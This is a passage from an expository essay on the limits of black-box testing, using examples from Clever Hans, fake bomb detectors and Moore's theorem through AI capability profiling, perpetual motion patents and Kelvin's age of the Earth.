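A failure normally proves much less than a success, because the conditions may have been wrong. Hans might have been tired, or upset by the crowd. But Pfungst often alternated tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody did. A bad mood would have spoiled both, so it's hard to explain the failures that way. In one case, Hans tapped 14 times when the number on the card was 8 and nobody knew it, then tapped 8 times when he got the same card again and the questioner had seen it.

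Pfungst established this limit before he knew how Hans got his right answers. He then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of tests when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Finally Pfungst noticed that von Osten was unknowingly cueing the horse. Von Osten leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked his head up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which made Hans stop.

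Von Osten had run experiments too, but drew the wrong conclusion from them. He believed that Hans could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly. When he blocked the sound, 95% of the answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the experiment, got right answers with the horse's ears covered, and attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten expected Hans to fail and moved his own head at the wrong time.

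Small mistakes in a test can hide a limit. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peeped round them. He was right in 72% of those tests, but in only 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly couldn't see anyone. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight. Together they give a success rate of about 53%, which makes it look as if Hans could answer correctly without seeing anyone.

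Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. This conclusion applies to one horse as his owner had trained him, and it leaves open whether another horse could learn to count. The tests also showed that people had underestimated Hans in one respect, since nobody had suspected that a horse could detect head movements too small for the people around him to notice.

### A bomb detector with nothing inside

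The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna, which the British businessman James McCormick sold as a bomb detector. He claimed it could find tiny quantities of explosives up to a kilometre away. The BBC's *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed* reports that he is thought to have sold more than 7,000 of the fakes, at up to £27,000 each, and that soldiers, police, border guards and hotel security staff trusted them. Iraq was the main buyer and used them at checkpoints in Baghdad.

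In *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better*, the physicist Michael Sutherland (2014) describes how he and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested the ADE 651. They hid explosives and ran the test double-blind, so that the person holding the detector didn't know the location and nobody could give it away by accident. Over many trials, the detector did no better than chance.

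An earlier device, the Mole, had failed in almost the same way as Hans. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, tested it with a salesman called Balais as the operator. According to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* (2013), the Mole scored perfectly when Balais could see where the explosive was, but no better than chance in double-blind trials. The British psychologist Bruce Hood has attributed the swinging of the ADE 651's antenna to its loose assembly and to small wrist movements that users don't notice making. If he is right, the antenna pointed wherever the user already suspected a bomb.

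An honest officer could trust such a device because it can be used thousands of times at a checkpoint without the officer ever seeing a clear failure. Suppose that one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and the antenna swings towards 5% of cars at random. Out of every 10,000 cars, the officer waves through about 9,500, and nearly all of them are harmless. A car with a bomb has a 95% chance of getting through, but the bomb explodes somewhere else, and the officer may never connect it with the checkpoint. When the antenna points at a harmless car, the officer can blame perfume, which McCormick falsely said contained traces of explosive.

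A good test needs far fewer trials. Suppose testers put an explosive in one of four closed boxes, ask the operator to find it, and do this twenty times. A guesser will be right about five times, and will get twelve or more right in less than one in a thousand such tests. A detector that is right nine times in ten will get fewer than twelve right in less than one in ten thousand tests. So twenty trials are enough to separate the two, even for a tester who has no idea how the detector is meant to work.

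The test can be this short because McCormick claimed that the device worked routinely, but chance-level results don't prove that it could never detect explosives. Sutherland also knew that people had opened the device and found a hollow box with no circuits or power source. The cards that supposedly tuned it to particular explosives contained only shop anti-theft tags. His team ran the trials in case the device still worked through some unknown effect.

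The Los Angeles Times' *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013) reports that a London court convicted McCormick of three counts of fraud in April 2013 and sentenced him to 10 years in prison that May. He later had to forfeit £8 million, according to Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam*. Before his conviction, related devices had failed tests by British army engineers in 1999, Home Office scientists in 2001, Sandia in 2002 and the US Navy in 2005, but sales had continued.

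We may not learn much from these detectors about how well sincere people judge a machine, because money distorted the judgements. Corruption Tracker cites an American inspector general's estimate that 75% of McCormick's revenue went on bribes. Some of the officials who vouched for the device probably had reasons unrelated to its performance. The guards who depended on it at checkpoints are a better example, since they had good reason to want it to work.

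### A box that opens on one code

A claim that a system can never do something is much harder to test. Suppose a tester has a steel box with a keypad of ten digits and a "clear" key. The box opens only if somebody presses "clear" and then types one particular six-digit code. The tester doesn't know that there is a code, and wants to find out whether the keypad can open the box at all. He makes a thousand attempts, each time pressing "clear" and typing six random digits, and the box stays shut.

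Each try has one chance in a million of being right, so the chance that a thousand random tries all miss is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.999

The tester had a 99.9% chance of missing the code. If he first thought the keypad was equally likely to work or to be a dummy, a thousand failures, which took him well over an hour, should lower his confidence that it works by less than 0.03 percentage points.

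He could work through the codes in order instead. At five seconds each, all million would take about 58 days. He can be certain that this will open the box only if he knows that the code has no more than six digits. If it had seven, every six-digit code would fail, and he might conclude that the keypad did nothing.

### Moore's theorem

Edward Moore, an American mathematician, proved in 1956 that this problem is completely general. His paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, deals with machines that are always in one of a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a state, possibly the one it was already in, and the machine gives an output that the tester can see. The state is the machine's only record of its past inputs.

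Moore showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give exactly the same results in that experiment but different results in some further one. This holds even if the tester has many identical copies of the machine and can run a separate series of inputs on each.

The idea of the proof is simple:

1. Take the longest series of inputs in the experiment, and say that it contains k inputs.
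2. Build a second machine that contains a copy of the first, plus a counter that goes up by one at every input.
3. Let the second machine give the same outputs as the first until the counter reaches k.
4. On the next input, let it give a different output.

The tester's thousand tries took 7,000 key presses, including the "clear" key. The results fit a box that never opens, but also one that counts key presses and opens on the 7,001st. If he keeps going for another year, he will rule out the second box, but not one with a bigger counter.

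Engineers rarely build boxes like that on purpose, but they sometimes build one by accident. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after being switched on continuously for 248 days, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow. A tester who ran the units normally for 200 days would have seen nothing wrong.

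The theorem also doesn't imply that the second machine is likely. The tester may have excellent reasons to think his box contains no counter. For example, he may know the company that made it and see no reason for it to install one. But those reasons come from his knowledge of boxes and their makers, and he couldn't have got them from the thousand tries.

### What an upper bound on the states makes possible

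If the tester knows the maximum number of states the machine could have, there are only finitely many machines it could be. Moore also showed that in this case, under some further conditions, a long enough experiment can identify the machine, or at least find one that behaves in exactly the same way.

The box shows why. In its simplest design, it only has to store the number of correct digits received in a row, from zero to five, so it has six states. A wrong digit returns it to zero, and the sixth correct digit opens it. Suppose the tester knows that the box has at most six states and that "clear" always returns it to the same one. The shortest route from there to any other state never passes through the same state twice, so it takes at most five key presses. A sixth press can then test whether the box opens from that state. If none of the million six-digit sequences opens the box, no sequence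 of any length will.

This outside testing proves that the box cannot do something, but only if the box has at most six states. If it might have seven, the tester must try ten million sequences, and if it might have eight, a hundred million.

The same growth appears in a more general method for checking a machine against a known design. The Soviet researcher M. P. Vasilevskii published it in 1973, and Tsun Chow developed it independently at Bell Laboratories in 1978. Suppose the design has n states and k possible inputs, but the machine might have up to e extra states that the design doesn't mention. The tester returns the machine to its starting state before each test and then applies, in order:

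- a sequence that should take it to one of the states in the design and try one input there;
- any sequence of up to e further inputs, in case the machine has an extra state that only shows itself later;
- a sequence that helps to tell the states of the design apart, to check that the machine has ended up in the right one.

If the machine passes all of these tests, and the bound on its states is correct, it matches the design on every possible input. The number of tests is at most

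(nk + 1) × (n − 1) × (1 + k + k² + … + kᵉ)

For a design with five states and ten inputs, the first two factors multiply to 204. The last one soon swamps them:

| Possible extra states | Tests needed, at most | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 3.4 minutes |
| 1 | 2,244 | 37 minutes |
| 2 | 22,644 | 6.3 hours |
| 5 | 22.7 million | 262 days |
| 10 | 2.27 trillion | 72,000 years |

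The method is practical if the tester is confident that the machine is at most slightly more complicated than its design. But it is hard to see how the tester could get that confidence from outside. Counting the memory inside the machine would give an upper bound on its complexity, but usually one too high to be useful. A single byte of memory allows 256 states, and the tester would need 10²⁵⁶ sequences to rule out every code that a box with 256 states could hold. A useful bound has to come from someone who has seen the design or the inside of the machine, so a tester who wants to prove a limit still needs some knowledge of the mechanism, though not most of it.

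Choosing codes more cleverly would not help the tester open the box, because every wrong code gets the same response, and he learns nothing about the others from it. If the box clicked after each correct digit, he could try the ten digits in the first place until he heard a click, do the same for each remaining place, and open the box after at most 60 tries instead of a million. The box would have just as many states, but each failure would show him how close he came.

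### Rare is not the same as impossible

Most testers have no bound on the states and settle for a claim about how often something happens. Statisticians have a convenient shortcut for the case in which it has never happened. If a tester makes n independent random trials and sees no event, then he can be 95% confident that the event occurs in at most about 3/n of such trials. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

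The rule comes from asking how high the rate p could be before a run of n trials without the event became surprising. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For the thousand tries at the keypad, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate is one in a million, so the bound is correct and very conservative. But someone who knows the code will open the box every time.

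These results are consistent because the rule of three assumes random input, and the person with the code doesn't type at random. A tester who has seen no openings can reasonably say that the box will rarely open for someone who presses keys blindly, but not that it won't open. The bound may somewhat reassure a parent worried about a toddler playing with the keypad, but it doesn't help an owner worried about a thief who has the code. Even the parent might want more assurance, because if the rate were 3 in 1,000, a toddler who made a hundred tries would have about a 26% chance of getting in.

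Hans's questioners overestimated him. Everyone who knew the answer and stood where he could see them gave him the signal he needed, so he nearly always succeeded, and people thought he could find the answers alone. The keypad's tester makes the opposite mistake, underestimating the box because they never enter the right input. In both cases, people misjudge the system because they overlook something about their own inputs.

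A standard test can itself change how a system behaves. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it was running. Repeating the official test would have given the same clean result every time. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

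### How long does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Sometimes people only need to know that a system's failure rate is low enough. Aviation authorities expect a system such as an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours of flight. Engineers could in principle check this by running the system under realistic conditions. By the rule of three, they would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

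Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its failure rate is one in ten billion per hour, so testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to about 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure reliability at this level by testing.

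Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, approached the question from the tester's state of belief. Suppose that someone starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. Its chance of doing so for another million hours is about 0.1%. If an engineer claims to be confident that it will run for a million hours after testing it for a thousand, nearly all of that confidence must come from something other than the test.

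Engineers can try to avoid the problem by having several teams write the same program separately, but the benefit depends on how independently the versions fail. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in only one hour out of ten billion. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers wrote versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because the same parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers would still have to test for as long as before to show that joint failures were rare enough.

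Airliners with computerised controls fly safely, which is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's argument. They argued that tests before such systems enter service can't justify very high confidence, not that the systems fail often. Besides testing, engineers check the design, keep it simple, prove some parts of it mathematically and look at how similar systems have fared. Most of this evidence comes from knowledge of how the system works. A fleet also builds up a track record over decades, but strictly this applies only to the software that was running at the time, and updates change the software.

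These figures matter less to someone who only wants to rely on a system for an ordinary task. A thousand good results may be a sound reason to trust the next one, as the computational reliabilists hold, but they give very little reason to believe that the system can't produce a disaster that would be unacceptable even once in a million results.

### Tasks that nobody has tried

All of these calculations assume that future use will resemble the tests. But people often want to know whether a system can do a task unlike any they have tried, and to judge that they need some way to compare the new task with the old ones.

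*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a high jumper. If you know only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, you can't predict how she will do at three metres, because the bar may have been very low. If you know that she reliably clears anything up to two metres and fails above it, you can confidently predict that she will fail at three metres, without knowing anything about muscles.

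This works because a higher bar is always harder to clear, so someone who can't clear 2.10 metres can't clear 3 metres either. The codes for the steel box aren't ordered by difficulty. Failing with 482,915 doesn't make 482,916 any less likely to work, so a tester can't extrapolate from the codes he has tried to the ones he hasn't. The prediction about the jumper also assumes that she will jump in the same way as before, since she might clear 3 metres easily with a pole.

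AI systems are a hard case because their tasks have no obvious measure of difficulty like the height of the bar. They can do some things that few people can do and fail at others that most people find easy, so difficulty for a person is a poor guide. Prunty and colleagues tried to construct scales for 18 basic capabilities, such as working memory and planning, with levels of demand from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very high). Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then rated nearly 20,000 test questions on every scale. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the models' ratings didn't agree. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded another.

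They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how far it could go on each scale. The basic quantity is the margin, which is the system's capability minus the question's demand. Leaving aside a constant, if a question needed only one capability, the chance of success would be

1/(1 + e^(−margin))

A system with a planning capability of 3 would have a 73% chance on a question with a demand of 2, a 27% chance at 4 and a 12% chance at 5. Most questions need several capabilities, and the researchers combined the margins with a formula that gives extra weight to the lowest. Suppose a system exceeds a question's demand for language by 3 but falls short on planning by 1. Averaging the margins would give it a 73% chance of success. The researchers' formula gives 42%, which seems more realistic, since writing well doesn't correct a bad plan.

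Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI and found that they had similar strengths and weaknesses. The systems were strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest on planning actions, reasoning about how to use things and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly for planning, where it scored 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best system. An overall percentage of right answers would not have shown this.

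It is less clear how well such profiles predict. Nobody knows the true capabilities of real systems, so the researchers tested their method on 20 artificial systems with known profiles. They simulated each system's answers and tried to work back to its profile. The estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses closely matched the true one (correlation 0.92). But they used the same formula to generate the answers and to interpret them, so this shows only that the method works if its assumptions are true. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether real systems fit those assumptions.

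The artificial systems also revealed an ambiguity much like Moore's. Raising every capability of a system and lowering the constant in the formula by the same amount leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The correlation between the true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when the researchers estimated a separate constant for each system, but 0.98 when they assumed that all the systems shared one. So they could estimate what a system is relatively good at from its answers alone, but they also needed that assumption to estimate how good it is overall.

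Lexin Zhou and colleagues, who developed the rating method in 2025, provide better evidence of prediction. They found that ratings of this kind predicted whether AI models would answer individual questions correctly, and did so better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions. The advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor. This shows extrapolation to untried tasks, although those tasks weren't necessarily harder than the familiar ones.

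Testing can find a system's limit only if the questions get hard enough for the system to fail. None of the questions that Prunty and colleagues used reached a demand of 5 on any of the eight merged capabilities, and only a small proportion of the ratings reached 4. Yet five of the six systems received scores between about 5.7 and 6.3 for factual knowledge, above the top of the scale. Those scores must rest partly on the assumptions in the formula, because the systems never faced questions that demanded so much knowledge. The researchers recommend using their final scores to choose which tasks to try first with an AI system, and don't treat the scores as probabilities of success on a job.

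## Can general laws set limits when the mechanism is unknown?

Trials alone can't prove that a machine will never do something. A tester also needs other knowledge, but it doesn't have to be about the machine. Some laws hold for everything in nature, and anyone who trusts such a law can apply it to a machine without knowing how the machine works. Patent examiners do this when an inventor claims to have achieved perpetual motion.

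### Perpetual motion at the patent office

In *Trevor Lyn Whatford* (2008), a UK Intellectual Property Office hearing officer considered a rotary device that was supposed to turn continuously because of an imbalance in its buoyancy. The officer upheld an objection that the device had no input of energy.

The examiner could make this objection without finding the mistake in the design. Energy is conserved, so any energy a machine delivers must come from outside it or from a store inside it. After one full turn, every part of such a wheel is back where it started, so the wheel stores as much energy as before. If nothing outside supplied energy during the turn, the wheel delivered none, however many floats and valves it has. A wheel without friction could spin forever, but it couldn't drive anything else without slowing down.

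*Section 4* of the British manual for patent examiners turns this into a rule. An invention must be capable of industrial application, and examiners treat anything "clearly contrary to well-established physical laws", such as a perpetual motion machine, as failing that test. They are more open-minded about doubtful theories. Since a 2008 judgment about BlackLight Power, an American company with an unorthodox theory of the hydrogen atom, an examiner with substantial doubt about a fact must ask whether the applicant's theory has a reasonable prospect of proving valid at a full trial with expert evidence. Hearing officers have considered whether the theory fits accepted ones, whether evidence matches its predictions and how many scientists in the field accept it. Perpetual motion machines don't get this treatment because the manual treats their impossibility as beyond substantial doubt.

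The US patent office (USPTO) doesn't ordinarily require a working model to show that an invention works, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion. Its best-known case concerned Joseph Newman, who sought a patent for a machine that he said produced more energy than it took in. He sued after the office refused, and the National Bureau of Standards tested the machine, which had a rotating magnet, a large coil and 116 nine-volt batteries. In *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) found that more power left the batteries than reached the load in every condition they tried. The machine's efficiency was at most 77%, according to *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability*, and an appeals court upheld the refusal.

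The bureau could measure the machine's output without examining Newman's theory, which nobody had asked it to do. But the law of conservation alone couldn't have refuted him. Kramer explains in *The Federal Court Dismantles an Obstacle for Perpetual Motion* that Newman denied having built a perpetual motion machine and said that his machine drew on newly discovered particles. If that had been true, the machine would have run on an unfamiliar fuel and broken no law.

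To apply the law, then, a judge must know about everything that carries energy into the machine or stores it inside. Kramer mentions an article that exposed the "hidden cranks" behind many supposed perpetual motion machines. A phone would also seem to run forever on a table with a hidden wireless charger.

### Carnot's limit on heat engines

Conservation of energy permits some machines that nobody can build. A ship that drew heat from the sea and turned all of it into motion, leaving colder water behind, would not violate it, because the ship would create no energy. The second law of thermodynamics rules this ship out, because under that law no machine that works in repeated cycles can take heat from a single source and turn all of it into work with no other effect.

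The French engineer Sadi Carnot had already found in 1824 that temperature limits every engine that runs on heat. In modern form, the limit is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

The engine takes in heat at T_hot and gives off waste heat at T_cold, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). For an engine working between 477°C (750 K) and 27°C (300 K), the efficiency limit is 1 − 300/750, or 60%.

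Suppose an inventor produces a sealed engine and claims that it reaches 70% between these temperatures. We can show that he is wrong without opening it:

1. For every 100 joules of heat it takes from the hot side, his engine would deliver 70 joules of work and release 30 joules to the cold side.
2. An ideal engine with an efficiency of 60% can run backwards. Given 60 joules of work, it takes 40 joules from the cold side and delivers 100 joules to the hot side.
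3. If his engine drives the ideal one, the hot side gets back everything it gave. The cold side has lost 10 joules, and 10 joules of work are left over.

Together the two engines would do what the impossible ship does. So his engine can't reach 70%, whether it runs on steam or an unknown fluid. Carnot wrongly thought heat was a fluid that nothing could create or destroy, but his limit survived when later physicists gave up that idea.

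The limit applies only to heat engines, so someone judging a sealed machine has to know that it is one. A hydrogen fuel cell makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction. The kind used in cars runs at about 80°C and turns roughly half of the hydrogen's energy into electricity, but a heat engine working between 80°C and 20°C could not exceed 17% efficiency. Someone who mistook a sealed fuel cell for a heat engine would wrongly conclude that it could not be as efficient as it is.

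### A limit from mathematics

Mathematics can also limit a machine whose design is unknown. Suppose a company sells a sealed box that reads any computer program with its input and always reports correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Programmers would love to have one, but an argument that goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no computer can do this:

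1. Suppose that the box works, and call the program inside it H.
2. Write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if someone gave it its own text. If H reports that it would stop, D runs forever. If H reports that it would run forever, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whatever H reports about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong.

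This is the halting problem. The proof works for any H, so a faster processor or a cleverer programmer won't help. But the proof assumes that the box only does what some computer program could do, and that the company claims the box is right about every program. A box could still be right about 99% of the programs a particular office writes, or sometimes report "don't know".

The proof also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. If a program has only n bits of memory, including the record of its place in the code, and receives no new input, it can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. A tester could therefore always find out whether the program stops by waiting long enough, as with the keypad whose number of states was known. Turing's limit doesn't cover this case, but with only 300 bits the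 wait could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, which is more than any computer will ever be able to finish.

### How much could a sealed phone hold?

A limit that holds for every mechanism can't use facts specific to one, so it is often far from what a particular machine does. For example, the owner of a sealed phone that weighs 0.2 kilograms and draws one watt might be told that it will run for a month on one charge, which would take about 2.6 million joules (2.6 MJ).

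Petrol releases about 46 MJ per kilogram when it burns. If the whole phone were petrol and could get oxygen from outside, it would hold about 9 MJ, so this bound doesn't exclude the claim. A real phone's 15 watt-hour battery holds 54,000 joules, which is about 170 times less. The bound depends heavily on what the judge is willing to assume:

| What the judge assumes about the 0.2 kg | Most energy it could hold | Running time at one watt |
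|---|---|---|
| Only that its energy can't exceed mass × (speed of light)² | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ J | 570 million years |
| It is all uranium-235, and every nucleus splits | 1.6 × 10¹³ J | 500,000 years |
| It is all petrol, with oxygen from outside | 9.2 MJ | 106 days |
| It is petrol and the oxygen to burn it | 2.0 MJ | 24 days |
| It contains a 15 watt-hour battery | 54,000 J | 15 hours |

Hydrogen holds about three times as much energy per kilogram as petrol, so the petrol figures aren't a limit for all chemical fuels. Only the limit in the first row can be calculated without a list of fuels, and it would let the phone run for longer than land animals have existed.

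Even so, the petrol bound is enough to rule out an extravagant claim. Heating a house through a cold winter might take 10,000 kilowatt-hours, or 36,000 MJ. A phone made of petrol would fall short by a factor of almost 4,000, so an owner who knows nothing about batteries can safely ignore an advertisement for a phone that heats the house. But a phone made of uranium-235 would hold enough energy for more than 400 winters, and a physicist in 1890 wouldn't have thought of that possibility.

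### Two lumps of uranium

Arthur C. Clarke imagined how a physicist of about 1890 might reject the atomic bomb on principle. Someone tells the physicist that two pieces of uranium-235, harmless when apart, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal if he brings them together suddenly. In Clarke's telling, the physicist could explain exactly why this was nonsense. Energy can't come from nowhere. It needs a clearly defined source, such as a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring, compressed gas or a spinning flywheel, and no such source could be at work here. The output would also be more than a million times that of the most powerful chemical reaction.

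His law was right, but his list of sources was incomplete. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and each releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules when it splits:

2.6 × 10²⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules

Completely splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as burning 2,800 tonnes of coal, at about 29 MJ per kilogram of coal. Matching Clarke's ten thousand tons would take about 3.6 kilograms of uranium. Energy is still conserved, because the products weigh about 0.9 grams less per kilogram than the original uranium.

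The physicist was right that the output was over a million times too large to come from chemical reactions. He should have concluded that the source wasn't chemical, but he took it as proof that there was no source.

People corrected the list long before they found the mechanism. After Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, physicists realised that atoms must contain a large store of energy. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) quotes a 1915 novel by the physicist Robert W. Wood and the writer Arthur Train, in which an ounce of uranium holds about as much energy as ten tons of coal. The true figure for fission is about 80 tons, so their guess was too low, but far closer than the 1890 physicist's. They did not know how to release that energy with two lumps of metal. Clarke thought that almost any scientist would have laughed at the idea of doing so until about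 1940, because even those who believed in atomic power imagined complicated electrical machines.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Clarke's physicist is imaginary, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics, set a famous limit on the age of the Earth that was badly wrong. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares his reasoning to working out how long a roast turkey has been in a freezer. The cold spreads inwards from the skin, so the longer the turkey has been there, the more gradually its temperature rises with depth.

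Kelvin supposed that the Earth began equally hot throughout and had been cooling from the surface ever since. Its age is then

t = T²/(π × κ × G²)

where T is how much hotter than the surface it was at the start, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is how fast the temperature rises with depth. With T at 3,900°C, G at 36°C per kilometre and κ at about 37 square metres per year, the answer is about 100 million years. Halving G would make the Earth four times as old. An age of 4.5 billion years, the modern figure, would need a rise of only about 5°C per kilometre, but the lowest measurement Kelvin quoted was about 17.

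Kelvin gave a range because his measurements were uncertain. American Scientist reports it as 24 million to 400 million years, but Scientific American's *Note on Sir William Thomson's Arguments for the Age of the Earth* quotes him as giving 20 million to 400 million and acknowledging "very wide limits". He later settled on about 20 million. The top of his original range was less than a tenth of the true age.

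Besides the conservation of energy, Kelvin assumed that the Earth was rigid and uniform in its physical properties, and that it had no undiscovered source of energy. Many people still believe that the last assumption was his mistake and that the discovery of radioactive heat exposed it. The physicist Ernest Rutherford encouraged this belief in a 1904 lecture. Kelvin was in the audience, and he beamed when Rutherford tactfully said that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody found a new source of heat.

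But adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation would hardly have changed his answer. Radioactive decay heats the whole mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick. If that heat could escape only by conduction, as Kelvin assumed, just the heat from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, about 5% of the mantle's volume, would have reached the surface in 100 million years.

Kelvin's mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction. *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (Stevenson, 2010) also identifies this as the main error. Hot rock deep in the Earth flows very slowly and carries heat upwards, so the temperature near the surface increases steeply with depth for far longer than it would with conduction alone. John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, pointed this out in 1895, before anyone knew about radioactive heat. Perry wrote that it was hopeless to look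 for an error in Kelvin's calculation, so he examined the assumptions. He calculated that with a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick and well-mixed fluid beneath it, the measurements would fit any age up to two or three billion years.

Kelvin had good evidence that the Earth was rigid, since the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres were as stiff as steel. But tides pull on the Earth for only hours at a time, and Perry replied that rock might be solid over hours and flow over a billion years. He reminded Kelvin of a demonstration in which Kelvin himself had put corks under a layer of shoemaker's wax and bullets on top. Nothing happened at first, but within a year the bullets had sunk to the bottom and the corks had risen to the top. Kelvin had taken a result about rock that was tested only over hours and applied it to millions of years.

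Unlike Clarke's physicist, Kelvin had built a particular mechanism into what looked like a limit from general laws. To see how much difference this made, we can calculate a limit without the mechanism. Cooling the Earth by 3,900°C would release very roughly 2 × 10³¹ joules, and the Earth now loses about 4 × 10¹³ joules a second. If it never lost heat more slowly than that, its original heat could have lasted up to about 16 billion years. This limit is correct, but far too loose to settle an argument with geologists.

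With the Sun, Kelvin did make the same mistake as Clarke's physicist. The only plausible source of sunlight he knew was the heat released as gravity pulled the Sun's matter together, and he calculated that this could have kept the Sun shining for no more than about 100 million years. He didn't know about nuclear fusion, although *The Age of the Earth* records his proviso about sources "now unknown to us". His results for the Sun and the Earth seemed to support each other, which made him more confident, but both were wrong, for different reasons.

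There was also evidence against Kelvin's limit. In 1859, Charles Darwin calculated that the Weald, a region of southern England, was 300 million years old (James, 2009, *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846–1862*). Darwin's figure was unreliable, but geologists had many other reasons to think the Earth was very old. When observations conflict with a limit derived from a law, an assumption behind the limit may be false. Kelvin seems to have taken that possibility less seriously than he should have.

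### Is the list complete now?

We can't tell whether our list of energy sources is missing some that nobody has discovered. Every earlier century lacked ideas that later proved essential, and people who think ours does too doubt that we can use present physics to work out what a much more advanced machine could do.

The opposing argument is that we know some domains extremely well, and *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as an example. Turning lead into gold requires removing three protons from each nucleus, and removing one takes several million times as much energy as an ordinary chemical reaction provides per atom. So Newton's guess that the phone might make gold is wrong for any phone that works by chemistry and electronics. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead, but they needed particle accelerators.

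Past revolutions in physics also changed old limits less than the argument from history suggests. Einstein's theory replaced Newton's laws of motion, but for an airliner at 250 metres per second their predictions differ by less than one part in a trillion. A new theory has to agree with the old one wherever careful tests have supported the old one, so it mostly changes what we expect elsewhere.

But "somewhere else" can look ordinary. Clarke's uranium sat at room temperature, and physicists had handled uranium for decades, but nobody had put that much uranium-235 in one place. It is therefore hard to be sure we know a domain well, because an untried arrangement of familiar materials may fall outside it.

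The law of conservation of energy itself has an excellent record. In the 1920s, physicists found that energy seemed to disappear when some radioactive nuclei emitted electrons, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the law. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying the energy away, and experimenters detected it in 1956.

A law rules nothing out if its defenders can always save it by inventing a particle. Pauli's proposal avoided this problem because experimenters could look for his particle, and they eventually found it. The problem is more serious for someone judging a sealed box. If the box may contain an unknown source of energy, conservation allows a 0.2-kilogram phone to run for 570 million years, a limit too high to be of much use to a buyer.

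*Strong uncontainability* gives one more reason to doubt that some surprising inventions are possible. For example, if an undiscovered law allowed travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why we see no sign of visitors from other stars. This is weak evidence, as the entry acknowledges, since there may be nobody to visit us, and it doesn't apply to most other inventions.

Present physics seems trustworthy enough to reject a machine that needs energy to come from nowhere. It is less trustworthy when the argument also needs a complete list of energy sources, although any particular inventor is still very unlikely to have found a new one. An examiner who refuses a patent for a wheel with no fuel relies only on conservation of energy. To reject Newman's particles as a source without a test, an examiner would also have had to assume that the list was complete, so there was a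 better case for measuring what his machine could do.

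## How accurately do lay people judge complex systems and machines?

A patent examiner can reject a wheel that supposedly runs without fuel because it would break a law that holds for every machine. Lay people know some general laws too, such as that a bath fills up when water comes in faster than it drains. But a law only helps people who notice that it applies, and experiments show that even people with scientific training often don't. Other researchers have asked people to predict which questions an AI system will get right, and compared these predictions with the system's actual results.

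### Bathtubs and the atmosphere

In systems research, a stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, and a flow is whatever adds to it or takes from it. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and the drain control its flows.

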